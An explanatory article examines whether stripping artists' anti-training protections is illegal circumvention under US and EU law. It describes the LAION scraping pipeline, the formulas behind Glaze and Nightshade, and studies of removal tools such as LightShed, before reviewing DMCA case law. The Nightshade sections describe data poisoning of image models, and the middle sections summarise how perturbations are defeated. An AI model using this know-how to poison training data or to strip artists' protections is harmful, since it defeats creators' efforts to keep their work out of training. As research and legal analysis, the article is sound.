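# Does stripping anti-training protections from data count as illegal circumvention?

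## What are anti-training protections, and what does stripping them mean?

Anti-training protections are measures that artists and publishers add to their works or websites to prevent, disrupt or forbid AI training on those works. They include text-file requests for AI companies' software to stay away, log-in pages, and small changes to a picture's pixels that distort what a model learns from it. Copies gathered for training have often lost these protections, either because someone removed them or because routine processing destroyed them. Copyright law in the United States and the European Union prohibits breaking certain technical locks on copyrighted works, but it is unsettled whether removing an anti-training protection counts as breaking such a lock.

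Suppose an illustrator protects a picture in two ways before posting it online. She runs it through Glaze, a University of Chicago program that slightly alters the pixels so that a model training on the picture will learn the wrong style. She also adds a notice to the file's metadata saying that nobody may use it to train generative AI. Later a scraper, a program that collects material from the web in bulk, downloads the picture and saves a smaller copy without the notice. The scraper's operator knows about Glaze and runs the whole collection through another program that finds and removes such pixel changes. The picture then goes into training with neither protection.

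This illustrator is hypothetical, but real artists protect their work the same way. Mignon Zakuga, who draws book covers and video-game art, runs each piece through Nightshade and then its sister program, Glaze, before she uploads it, according to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*. People had downloaded the two programs almost nine million times, the University of Cambridge reported in 2025 when it announced LightShed, a program that removes their effects. Academic researchers built LightShed to warn artists that the existing tools are weak. It shows that the protections can be removed, but it isn't evidence that AI companies remove them.

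Illustrators find work by posting their art online, so avoiding all this by not posting could hurt their careers. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,200 people, nearly all of them artists, and found that over 95% of the artists put their art online. Of those, 53% expected to post less or take work down because of AI mimicry, and 55% of that group thought that doing so would significantly affect their careers. A useful protection therefore has to leave the picture visible to any human visitor, which matters a good deal for the law.

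### From a web page to a training set

The route is well documented for LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-and-caption pairs. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues explain in *LAION-5B* (2022) that the team started from Common Crawl's copies of web pages instead of crawling the web themselves. Common Crawl is an organisation that has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a snapshot of around 3 billion of them roughly every month. The team searched the code of those pages for images with alt-text, the short description that screen-reader software can read out to a visually impaired visitor. That gave them a list of image addresses with captions, and about 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the pictures.

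The team then removed pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. They ran the rest through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, and measured how closely the two lists point the same way (their cosine similarity, where 1 means exactly the same direction). They dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. This step removed around 90% of the original 50 billion pairs. None of these filters concerns permission, and Shan and colleagues point out that the collectors left copyrighted images in. The method seems to have changed little since then. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists quality filters, language identification and de-duplication as typical for datasets of this kind.

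The team released a table that lists each picture's address, caption, dimensions and similarity score, plus scores from automatic detectors for watermarks and sexual content. It has no column for the author's wishes. Anyone who wants to train on the pictures has to download them again from their original addresses. One tool for this is *img2dataset*, available on PyPI and written by Romain Beaumont, who also worked on LAION-5B. By default, it resizes every picture to fit a square of 256 by 256 pixels, pads the gaps with white, and saves the result as a JPEG, a format that discards some detail. Users can change these settings or turn off re-encoding. Using the tool, ten machines downloaded and processed all of LAION-5B in a week.

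During training, the software converts each picture into numbers that represent its visual features, and the model predicts those numbers from the caption. After each prediction, the software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to reduce the error slightly. Over many examples, the model learns to associate words, including artists' names, with shapes, colours and drawing styles.

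On a much smaller scale, one person can do the same to a single artist by taking a finished open-source model and training it a bit further on that artist's work, which is known as fine-tuning. Shan and colleagues say this can take as few as 20 pictures and under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. They designed Glaze mainly for this situation. The person doing the fine-tuning knows exactly whose pictures they are using, while the operator of a five-billion-image pipeline mostly does not.

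### Barriers, signals and perturbations

Anti-training protections come in three kinds, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when a machine ignores them.

An access barrier is a technical gate between a visitor and the content, such as a password, a paywall, an encrypted file address or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell humans from bots). A machine can't get the content unless it gets past the gate. Publishers can also set up a firewall that recognises AI crawlers by name or network address and blocks them. *Generative AI Opt-Out Best Practice Recommendations* (2025), from IPTC, the news media's technical standards body, calls this kind of blocking the only sure way to keep bots from indexing a site. However, someone must keep the list of crawlers up to date, and a careless rule can block search engines too. A log-in page also turns away some of the people the artist wanted to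 reach.

An opt-out signal is a machine-readable statement that a work may not be used for training. The most common is robots.txt, a text file in which a site owner lists crawlers by name and the pages they should not visit. Others are the "noai" tag, which the art site DeviantArt introduced in 2022, and a "Data Mining" field inside an image file, which can hold the value "Prohibited for Generative AI/ML training". A machine that ignores these signals still gets complete, undamaged copies of the works. IPTC describes robots.txt as "only a recommendation", and many publishers have told IPTC that some AI bots ignore the file.

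Whether a protection is a barrier or a signal depends on its mechanism much more than on its message. A publisher can name a crawler in robots.txt to request that it stay away, or name the same crawler in a firewall rule to block it.

Many artists have neither option in practice. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. It also measured more than 1,100 artist websites and found that most used hosting services that do not let customers edit the file. Fewer than 17% of the artists who could edit it had used it to disallow AI crawlers. The absence of a signal is therefore weak evidence of what an artist wants.

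A protective perturbation is a set of small changes to an image's pixels, hard for people to see, that mislead a model training on it. A scraper can still open, display and copy the image as usual, and the damage occurs only when a model trains on it. Glaze changes an image so that a model's feature extractor represents it as closer to another style. A model trained on enough of these images produces art in a recognisably different style when a user asks for the artist's own. Nightshade targets concepts more broadly, and a few hundred treated images can be enough to make a model confuse cats with dogs. *Nightshade* (2023) also presents such tools as a possible economic incentive for model trainers to license the data they use.

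### Four acts that people call stripping

Stripping a protection means removing, neutralising or discarding it, on purpose or as a side effect of processing. The term covers four acts that a court might treat very differently.

One way around a protection is to ignore a signal while leaving it in place. By default, img2dataset skips any image that arrives with a "noai" notice in its HTTP header, the block of information a server sends along with a file, but a user can choose to change a single setting and download everything regardless. Scrapers also often miss signals without anyone choosing to ignore them. Spawning, a company that builds opt-out tools, explains in *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* that a web page usually contains only links to its images, which the browser fetches separately. If the artist's "noai" tag is in the page and the scraper works from a list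 of image links, the scraper never reads the tag.

Deleting a signal goes a step further, because the next person to use the dataset cannot know that the signal existed. IPTC warns that stripping of image metadata "commonly does occur" and that rightholders cannot prevent it. Ordinary tools probably do much of this. When img2dataset re-encodes a picture, it saves the EXIF data (such as camera settings) in a separate file, but the fields it lists do not include XMP, the part of an image file that holds the Data Mining field. With text, the deletion can be more deliberate. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* describes "cleaning" as cutting navigation buttons, "Read more" links and similar text from scraped pages, and notes that this sometimes removes the name of the author or owner too. It cites a 2025 court filing in which Meta said that it had removed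 such information, along with other repetitive text, as a standard step to improve performance.

The third act is to remove a perturbation deliberately, as LightShed does. The program first detects whether an image was altered with a known tool, then removes the alterations using patterns it learned from publicly available examples.

Finally, ordinary processing can weaken a perturbation incidentally. The protection consists of fine pixel changes, and resizing and JPEG compression both rewrite pixels, so they may remove some of it along with other fine detail. Experiments are needed to determine how much survives. This is legally awkward because the operator may never have heard of Glaze. A single default run of img2dataset over the illustrator's picture could remove her tag and weaken her cloak without anyone having decided to do either.

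Getting past an access barrier is a different matter again, and much closer to what anti-circumvention law was always for.

### Copyright and the law of locks

Two bodies of law bear on these acts, and they protect different things.

Copyright gives authors control over the copying of their expression, such as a drawing or a paragraph, but not the ideas behind it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) applies that rule to artists and concludes that copyright does not protect style as a separate element of a work. The office reasons that protecting style would conflict with the statute's exclusion of ideas, and that in most cases nobody can define a style apart from particular works. Lawyers made the same point in 2025, when an OpenAI image model began producing pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The rule is settled,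 but some legal scholarship challenges it. The office cites the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, who argues that some of what people call style is copyrightable some of the time. *When Style Becomes Substance* (2026), in the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property, explores ways to bring style under protection, including by analogy with architecture.

Even under this rule, an artist may have an infringement claim, because training on her pictures involves copying the pictures themselves, which are expression. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that using an artist's works to train a system that imitates her may support such a claim in some situations. The claim would be about the copying, with the imitation as context.

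Anti-circumvention law applies to the act of defeating a technological protection measure (TPM), a technical measure that copyright law protects against circumvention. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) gives the everyday examples of decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorised device and bypassing the password on a music streaming service. If the person then copies the film or song, that copying may also be infringement, which a court would judge separately under the ordinary copyright rules.

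This layer of legal protection goes back to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) Copyright Treaty, adopted in Geneva in December 1996. Article 11 requires countries to provide legal remedies against the circumvention of "effective technological measures", but the treaty does not define "effective". Authors must be using the measures in connection with their rights under copyright, and the measures must restrict acts that neither the author nor the law has permitted. Article 12 separately covers people who knowingly remove electronic details of a work's author, owner or terms of use when they know, or in civil cases have reason to know, that this will help or hide an infringement.

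The US Congress implemented the treaty with the *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (1998), whose section 1201 contains the rules on circumvention. The EU implemented it with *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001), usually known as the InfoSoc Directive, whose version is in Article 6, *Obligations as to technological measures*. The two laws word their tests differently, but both are based on Article 11 of the treaty.

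All of these texts are more than twenty years older than Glaze, and they fit some of the three kinds of protection better than others. A password is clearly the kind of measure Article 11 describes. An opt-out signal clearly expresses the author's refusal but restricts nothing by technical means, so it looks more like the information described in Article 12. Perturbations are harder to classify. They resemble a lock because they are technical, an artist applies them to her own work to prevent a use she has not allowed, and removing them cleanly takes a purpose-built program. But anyone can open, view and copy the picture without removing them. They interfere with a model's ability to learn her style, which copyright leaves anyone free to learn. It is therefore unclear whether a measure can "restrict" an act that it lets everyone carry out, if it only makes the result useless.

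## How do Glaze and Nightshade work, and how well can they be removed?

Both tools rely on a difference between what people see in a picture and what an image model takes from it. A component called the feature extractor turns each picture into a list of numbers that represents its visual features, and the model learns from that list. The numbers work like coordinates, making each picture a point in a space with very many dimensions, called feature space. Pictures that the extractor treats as similar are close together in this space.

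Distance in feature space only roughly matches the differences people see, so the right pattern of tiny pixel changes can move a picture far in that space without anyone noticing. Glaze and Nightshade both search for such patterns, but they move the picture to different parts of the space and aim to disrupt different people's training.

### Glaze: moving a picture towards another style

Earlier tools of this kind hid faces from recognition software, but Shan and colleagues found that they worked badly on art. They shift all of a picture's features at once, and an image generator's features record objects, positions and colours as well as style, so most of the change doesn't affect style. Glaze tries to change only the style features. Nobody has a mathematical definition of style, so Glaze uses style transfer, an existing technique that redraws a picture in another style but keeps its contents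 and layout. The differences between the original and the redrawn version are then mostly differences in style.

For the illustrator in the earlier example, Glaze would work like this:

1. It picks a target style. It finds the average position of her pictures in feature space and measures how far away a large set of candidate styles lies (1,119 of them in the original tests). Then it chooses at random among those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance. A style too close to hers would make little visible difference.
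2. It makes a copy of each picture in the target style, for example as a Van Gogh oil painting.
3. It searches for a small change to the original's pixels that brings the original's features close to the copy's. She posts the altered original, and nobody else sees the copy.

The third step solves this problem:

$$\min_{\delta_x}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta_x),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_x|<p$$

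Here $x$ is her picture and $\delta_x$ is the "cloak", the changes Glaze makes to its pixels. $\Phi$ is the feature extractor, $T$ is the target style, and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the copy of her picture in that style. $\mathrm{Dist}$ is the distance between two points in feature space. $|\delta_x|$ is the visible size of the change, and $p$ is the maximum Glaze allows. Glaze estimates visible size with LPIPS, which tracks how different two images look to people.

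In practice the program turns the limit into a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta_x}\ \lVert \Phi(x+\delta_x)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\rVert_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta_x)-p,\ 0)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two sets of features. The second is zero while the change stays within the limit and grows once the change exceeds it, and $\alpha$ sets the second term's weight. The original version ran 500 rounds of adjustment per picture, which took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

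Shan and colleagues argue that Glaze can protect an artist even if the mimic's model learns only a blend of her style and the target style. Someone who wants her clean realism has little use for a version with thick Van Gogh brushstrokes.

### Nightshade: tying a word to the wrong thing

Glaze assumes that a large share of the mimic's training pictures have been cloaked. That is plausible when someone fine-tunes a model on 20 pictures by one artist, but not when a company trains on billions. Nightshade, from the same Chicago team, targets large models by exploiting how rarely any one concept appears in their training data. *Nightshade* examined LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million image-text pairs, and found that over 92% of concepts each appear with fewer than 0.04% of the images. An attacker who wants to change what a model learns about dogs therefore only has to outweigh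 the dog pictures, rather than the whole dataset.

Suppose the aim is to make the word "dog" produce cats. Nightshade starts from real dog pictures whose captions are clearly about dogs. It also has an open-source model generate typical pictures of cats, which serve as anchors. It then alters each dog picture so that its features match those of a cat:

$$\min_{\delta}\ D\big(F(x_t+\delta),\ F(x^a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert<p$$

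In this formula, $x_t$ is the real picture that goes with caption $t$, $x^a$ is the cat anchor, and $\delta$ is the change to the pixels. $F$ is the feature extractor, $D$ is the distance between features, and $p$ is the limit on visible change, again on the LPIPS scale. The altered picture still looks like a dog and has an accurate caption, so a person checking the data would not notice the change. Altered pictures also have an outsized effect on training because they all pull the model in the same direction, while ordinary dog pictures vary so much that their influences partly cancel out.

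Neither program locks the file. A treated image still opens and copies normally, and a training run that includes it finishes without an error. Other software can mostly still read the picture too. In the makers' own tests, captioning models generally recognised what was in Glazed and Nightshaded images. Treated files also carry no warning. *GLEAN* (Kim and Woo, 2024) notes that Glazed pictures in circulation have no label identifying them.

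### What the makers measured in 2023

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze by trying to imitate artists' styles themselves. They used between 26 and 34 unpublished pieces from each of four working artists, and work by 195 historical artists from a public art dataset. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each artist's pictures, with and without Glaze's cloaks, and asked other artists to judge the imitations for a sample of 13 artists. Judges saw four imitations beside four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. At least ten judges rated each attempt.

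With Glaze at a limit of 0.05, 93.3% of judges rated the protection successful or very successful, compared with 4.6% without Glaze. An imitation counted as a success for Glaze if it was either ugly or in the wrong style.

Glaze's protection held up fairly well in harder tests. Its success rate was 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, and above 90% when the mimic used a different feature extractor from the artist. In a survey of 1,156 artists, over 92% said they would post work cloaked at the 0.05 level, and about a third would accept a limit of 0.2, at which the damage is obvious. By June 2023, Glaze had been downloaded more than 740,000 times.

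Researchers tested Nightshade on four image generators, one trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs and three existing models updated with 100,000 new pairs each. They attacked 121 concepts, from everyday objects to art styles. An automatic classifier and 185 online participants judged whether the outputs matched the prompts. Attacks with 50 altered pictures succeeded 70 to 80% of the time, and attacks with 200 succeeded at least 84% of the time. Attacks also affected related words, so targeting "dog" damaged the outputs for "puppy" and "husky". When the researchers attacked 250 concepts in one model with 100 pictures each, its overall scores fell below those of an image generator from 2017.

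Those small numbers may not apply to larger datasets. In the model trained from scratch, an attack needed about 2% as many altered pictures as there were clean pictures related to the concept. About 0.1% of the images in a typical large dataset have "dog" in the caption. If the 2% ratio held for a dataset the size of LAION-Aesthetic, an attack on "dog" would take roughly 12,000 altered pictures, and more if clean pictures of related concepts such as puppies and wolves are counted. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, so 12,000 pictures is conceivable. But it is far more than 50, and artists who don't coordinate will target many different words.

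### How well the protection survives

There are three broad ways to defeat a perturbation. Robust training leaves the pictures unchanged and trains the model to be less affected by the perturbation. General image processing runs every picture through ordinary tools that happen to disturb fine pixel patterns. Detect-and-subtract methods learn what a particular tool's changes look like, then find and remove them.

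Glaze's makers tested the first two types on it and reported that it withstood both. After robust training, more than 88.7% of judges still rated the protection a success, partly because the training made the model's pictures worse. After image processing, including attempts to repair the quality afterwards, the figure stayed above 85.3%.

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) got very different results. The researchers tested Glaze and two similar academic tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and tried four ways around the protection, three of which only processed the pictures before fine-tuning. Five online judges then compared each result with an imitation made from unprotected pictures.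 The score is the share of judges who preferred the version made from protected pictures, so it is near 0% if the protection works perfectly and 50% if it does nothing.

The best method reached a median above 40% against all three tools. It used only general image processing that already existed when the tools came out, and Hönig and colleagues concluded that low-skilled forgers could have done the same from the start.

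The result without any removal may be more damaging to Glaze. When the same researchers fine-tuned on Glazed pictures using a popular script slightly different from the makers' own, the score was already 30%. They calculate that the makers' original figures imply at most 10%. The difference matters because artists can't control which script a stranger uses.

This study has weaknesses too. It covers ten artists. The judges were online workers with no particular training in art, because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to help expose flaws in the tools. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary people are the ones who buy illustrations, which seems fair. Protection also varied a lot between artists.

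Detect-and-subtract methods came next. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) tested the removal program mentioned earlier, which recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. The best filters in tests by Nightshade's makers caught 47% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

The 99.98% is a detection rate and doesn't measure how well a model learns from the cleaned pictures. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed removes Nightshade effectively, and they also tested it on Glaze. According to LightShed's project page, they share the code only on request and only for research.

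Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) offer an explanation for why detection is so easy in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. They found that the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade have low entropy, meaning they are regular and fairly predictable, and that they follow the contours of the underlying picture. Random noise would be much harder to reconstruct. Using both tools on one picture, as some artists do, made the pattern easier to detect. The main analysis covers only nine pictures in four versions each and relies on LightShed as the detector, so it mostly describes what LightShed picks up. However, the findings fit the results from Kim and Woo, who built a much smaller detect-and-subtract program for Glaze.

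### Newer tests, and what routine processing does

By 2026, removal no longer needed a specialised program. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose image models to defeat six protection schemes, without adapting the models to any of them. The six included Mist but not Glaze or Nightshade. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 19 Mist-protected Van Gogh paintings, and a classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the outputs with the protection intact, 48.2% after a specialised removal method, and 74.6% after a general-purpose model had processed the paintings. They also found that LightShed failed to remove Mist properly, so its success with Nightshade doesn't carry over to every protection tool.

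*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that removal works even with a different model from the one the protection targets. *VOID* (2026) presents a new protection tool and reports that it keeps much of its effect under smoothing, compression, dedicated removal methods and adaptive training. That would be an advance, but its robustness scores use FID, an automatic measure of image quality that the Glaze team considers unreliable for this purpose. Glaze also did well in its first tests, but less well when outsiders tested it.

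*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, applied six protection methods, again not including Glaze, to 300 artworks. It set a pass mark at the point where human raters judged about half of the imitations to be unusable or no longer in the artist's style. Against strong removal, only about half of the artworks passed with the best single method at maximum strength.

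Their results also help show how much protection a perturbation loses when a scraper resizes and compresses a picture. Compression alone seems to do limited damage. With one setting for all artworks, chosen with JPEG compression in mind, between 63% and 79% still passed after compression, depending on the measure. In the original Glaze tests, 87.4% of judges still called the protection a success after heavy compression.

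The effect of resizing is less clear. Martin and colleagues say Glaze keeps some of its effect under moderate rescaling, but shrinking a large illustration to 256 pixels, as img2dataset does by default, is probably more than moderate. So a bulk pipeline that wasn't designed to remove Glaze probably weakens the cloak without reliably removing it.

### How the makers have answered

The first published removal method designed for these tools was IMPRESS, by Cao and colleagues (2023), which alters a Glazed picture further to try to restore its original features. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the code and raised several objections in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*.

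Cao and colleagues had tested IMPRESS mainly on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the model already knew before any fine-tuning. When the Glaze team tried it on two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations had many flaws. IMPRESS also did badly on smooth styles such as realism, and it blurred uncloaked pictures. The team also objected to the scoring, which used a classifier that checks whether an imitation belongs to the right genre, because a poor imitation can still pass that test. The original Glaze paper had used the same kind of classifier as a secondary measure, and the team dropped it in October 2023.

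These are reasonable criticisms of IMPRESS, though the evidence for them is mostly side-by-side pictures from four artists. They don't undermine the later evidence against Glaze. Hönig and colleagues used human judges, and their best method did about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%). Glaze's makers responded with Glaze 2.1, which targets the methods in that study, and pointed out that those methods also reduce picture quality somewhat. Kim and Woo then trained their program on Glazed pictures, including some made with version 2.1. Their 20 volunteers compared imitations of Van Gogh and preferred the one based on cleaned pictures 40% of the time, the one based on Glazed pictures 9% of the time, and the one based on unprotected originals the rest of the time. The test was small and covered only historical artists, but it suggests that Glaze 2.1's protection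 can still be weakened.

An update also can't strengthen the protection on a Glazed picture that someone has already downloaded, while removal methods keep improving. Glaze's makers acknowledged this in their 2023 paper, which says they are "under no illusion that Glaze will remain future-proof in the long run" and presents the tool as a way to help artists until law and regulation catch up. Their reply on IMPRESS also raises the open question of whether section 1201 applies to attempts to defeat Glaze.

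Their other defence is that imperfect protection still raises developers' costs. *Nightshade* argues that any filter has to work across millions or billions of pictures, and that a developer who has already trained on poisoned data can do little except go back to an older model. Even if a company detects Nightshaded pictures and discards them, the artist gets what she asked for. LightShed undercuts that last point because a company can use it to clean the pictures and keep them.

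The cost of removing the protection depends on who is training the model. Someone copying a single illustrator, the case Glaze was built for, has about 20 pictures to clean, which costs almost nothing. A company with billions of pictures has to either run a detector over all of them to find the small protected share or clean every one. That is presumably expensive, although *Nightshade* gives no estimate. The cost argument is therefore much stronger for Nightshade than for Glaze.

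### The technical facts a court would need

Glaze and Nightshade alter the pixels of the work itself. No key, password or licensed reader gives an approved user the clean version, so an AI company with the artist's permission would have to ask her for the original file.

"Removal" can also mean two things. Detect-and-subtract methods try to recover the original picture, while general image models in effect redraw it. Pleimling and colleagues compared pictures with their unprotected originals on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Mist-protected pictures scored 0.81, but only 0.43 after a general-purpose model had processed them. By that measure, the processed pictures were further from the originals than the protected ones were, even though they were far more useful for copying the artist's style.

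A treated picture works like any other for people, browsers and scrapers. The change targets the feature extractors inside image generators, and it affects some more than others. Most of the tests described here used Stable Diffusion 2.1 or models of a similar age, and Kang and colleagues list protection designed for newer kinds of model as an open question.

How reliably Glaze works depends on what the imitator does. It disrupted imitation in nearly every case under its makers' own test conditions, noticeably less often with a different training script, and hardly at all on average against someone who set out to defeat it. An average may be of little use to a court considering one illustrator's pictures, though. Kang and colleagues found that the effect of the same protection at the same strength varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs on the same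 artwork. To find out whether a protection worked on a particular picture, an expert would have to train on that picture, preferably several times and with the model the defendant used.

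## What does US law require before an act counts as circumvention?

Section 1201 of the DMCA treats a lock on getting to a work differently from a lock on copying it. It also treats breaking a lock differently from making or supplying the tools to break it. The U.S. Copyright Office sets out the four combinations in a grid, roughly like this:

| | Defeating the measure | Making or supplying tools to defeat it |
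|---|---|---|
| **Access control** | Illegal under § 1201(a)(1) | Illegal under § 1201(a)(2) |
| **Copy control** | Legal under section 1201, though the copying may infringe copyright | Illegal under § 1201(b) |

An access control, such as the encryption on a film disc, restricts who can see or hear a work. A copy control lets people see or hear the work but limits what they can do with it. In *Lexmark Int'l v. Static Control Components* (2004), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the example of streaming, where the viewer can watch the film but can't keep a copy.

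The gap in the bottom row means that if a court decides an artist's anti-training protection is only a copy control, a company doesn't violate section 1201 by removing it. The artist could still sue over the copying itself, but in that case the company can plead fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence.

She might also have a claim against whoever supplied the removal tool. The tool rules apply if someone designed the tool mainly for circumvention, if it has little commercial use apart from circumvention, or if the supplier markets it for circumvention. Ordinary image-resizing software would probably not meet any of these conditions. The rules cover services as well as products. They also forbid "manufacture", so a company that writes a removal program only for its own use may be at risk too. That reading is uncertain, because the list of forbidden conduct ends with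 "or otherwise traffic in", which suggests that Congress had suppliers in mind.

### The three definitions

Most disputes turn on three definitions in section 1201, whose full text is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 121*.

To "circumvent" an access control means to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it without the copyright owner's authority. The statute gives descrambling and decryption as examples. These verbs are broad. "Remove" would cover deliberately deleting a protection, and "impair" might even cover a resize that accidentally weakens one, since the definition does not require knowledge or intent. Judge Merritt's concurrence in *Lexmark*, which no other judge joined, would have required plaintiffs to prove a purpose of piracy.

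Because these verbs are so broad, a lot depends on whether the protection qualifies as a measure that "effectively controls access to a work". It does if, in its ordinary operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can gain access. A password is information in this sense, and decryption inside a licensed player is a process. Congress didn't define "access" or "technological measure", so courts have had to work out what both terms mean.

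The definition for copy controls is looser. A measure "effectively protects a right of a copyright owner" if it ordinarily "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits the exercise of a right". Read literally, this describes a measure that restricts the copyright owner. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit took it to mean technology that allows access but prevents copying or some other infringing act. The measure doesn't have to require a key or an authorised process, and it only has to limit the act. However, the act must be one that copyright reserves to the owner, such as reproducing the work or performing it in public. Learning from a work isn't a reserved act, although making copies in order to learn from them may be.

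In section 1201, Congress applied the label "copy control technology" to a signal that spoils a copy without preventing it from being made. The section restricts the manufacture and sale of certain analogue video recorders that fail to respond to this "colorstripe" signal. A recorder that does respond still makes a recording, but the recording plays back with "distracting visible lines through portions of the viewable picture". Colorstripe is the closest thing in section 1201 to a protective perturbation, but it spoils the copy for human viewers, while Glaze spoils it only for training.

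Section 1201 doesn't require makers of most other consumer electronics, telecommunications and computing products to design them to respond to any particular protection, provided that the products don't break the tool rules in some other way. This probably helps developers whose software never looks for an opt-out signal.

### Access controls that let the public in

Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, notes that the Supreme Court has not interpreted the ban on circumventing access controls. Saylor is the trial judge in UMG v. Suno, a suit by record companies against an AI music generator, and the order collects the main precedents from other courts. Of these, only the appeals court decisions bind other courts, namely the trial courts below them.

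The oldest line of cases concerns DVDs. In 1996 the film studios and their partners developed the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts the contents of a disc. Decrypting them requires digital keys, which the studios licensed to makers of DVD players on condition that they kept the keys secret. A licensed player could play the film but not copy it.

The Second Circuit has held that buying a DVD gives someone authority to view it but not to decrypt it, so decrypting a purchased disc can still be circumvention. The case concerned DeCSS, a program that decrypts a DVD and saves the film as an ordinary file. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, wrote it after he and two other people extracted keys from a licensed player in September 1999. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS on his website, and eight studios sued him under the ban on tools for defeating access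 controls. Corley argued that buyers have the copyright owner's authority to view a DVD, so decrypting it to watch it can't be circumvention. The court rejected this because the exemption covers only people whom the copyright owner has authorised to decrypt the disc.

The Ninth Circuit followed this reasoning in *Disney Enterprises v. VidAngel* (2017). VidAngel bought film discs, decrypted them with software, copied the films to a computer and streamed them to customers with objectionable parts filtered out. It repeated Corley's argument and also argued that the encryption was really a copy control, so defeating it was lawful. Its reason was that the studios allowed buyers to decrypt discs to watch them and objected only to decrypting them to copy.

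The court also rejected this argument, because nothing in the statute prevents one measure from being both an access control and a copy control. VidAngel compared itself to someone who had the key to a locked room and went in only to photograph the contents. The court answered that VidAngel never had the keys, which went only to authorised players. The ruling was on a preliminary injunction, so the court considered whether the studios were likely to win, but it was firm in its reading of the statute.

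An access control can let in anyone who uses the approved route, which matters for websites because publishers usually want every human visitor to see the work. An access control also doesn't have to prevent copying. In Corley's case, the trial record left it largely unclear how far CSS itself prevented copying, and a defence expert said that an exact copy of an encrypted disc would play like the original. CSS qualified as an access control because nobody could watch the film until an authorised player had decrypted it.

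### A lock beside an open door

Lexmark's printers ran an authentication check on toner cartridges so that only approved ones would work. Static Control sold a chip that let other companies' cartridges pass the check. Lexmark sued under the ban on tools for defeating access controls, arguing that the check controlled access to the copyrighted software inside the printer.

The trial court agreed, relying on a dictionary that defined "access" as the ability to enter, obtain or make use of something. Nobody could use the software without passing the check. The Sixth Circuit reversed because the check blocked only one kind of access. It stopped people from running the software without an approved cartridge, but anyone who bought the printer could still read the software from its memory and copy it. The court compared this to locking the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

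The judges accepted that preventing "use" had been enough in the DVD cases, but explained why the printer software was different. A film exists both as data on a disc and as the pictures and sound that a player produces from it, and CSS kept people from those pictures and sound. Running the printer software controlled the paper feed and motor but produced no further creative work. An artist's lawyer could try to build on this passage, but it doesn't fit well, since people can already see everything creative in a posted picture.

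*Lexmark* also shows that the measure has to guard a work that copyright protects. One of the two programs in the case was a very short program that calculated toner levels, and the court doubted that copyright covered it. Section 1201 couldn't protect the program to the extent that copyright didn't. An artist's picture easily meets this requirement, but her style apart from any picture wouldn't.

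The Fifth Circuit applied the same reasoning in Digital Data Systems v. Petrolink (2020), as Saylor recounts. Digital Data's software collected drilling data and wrote it to a database. Its query interface ran only while a USB dongle, a small hardware key, was plugged into the laptop. But the database used an ordinary open-source application, which Petrolink used to open it directly. The dongle didn't effectively control access to the database, because people could reach the data without the dongle.

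The Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc* (2010) concerned Glider, a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft for its owner. MDY sold Glider, and Blizzard, the game's publisher, used a program called Warden to detect bots and disconnect them from its server. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Says DMCA Anticircumvention Provision Gives New Access Prevention Right* (2011), the court considered the parts of the game separately. Warden didn't control access to the elements stored on a player's own computer, because the player could reach those regardless. It did control access to the "dynamic" elements, the live game that exists only while a player is connected to the server, so MDY was liable for dealing in a circumvention tool. The trial court had divided the game similarly, according to Stanford CIS (2009), Stanford Law School's internet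 law centre.

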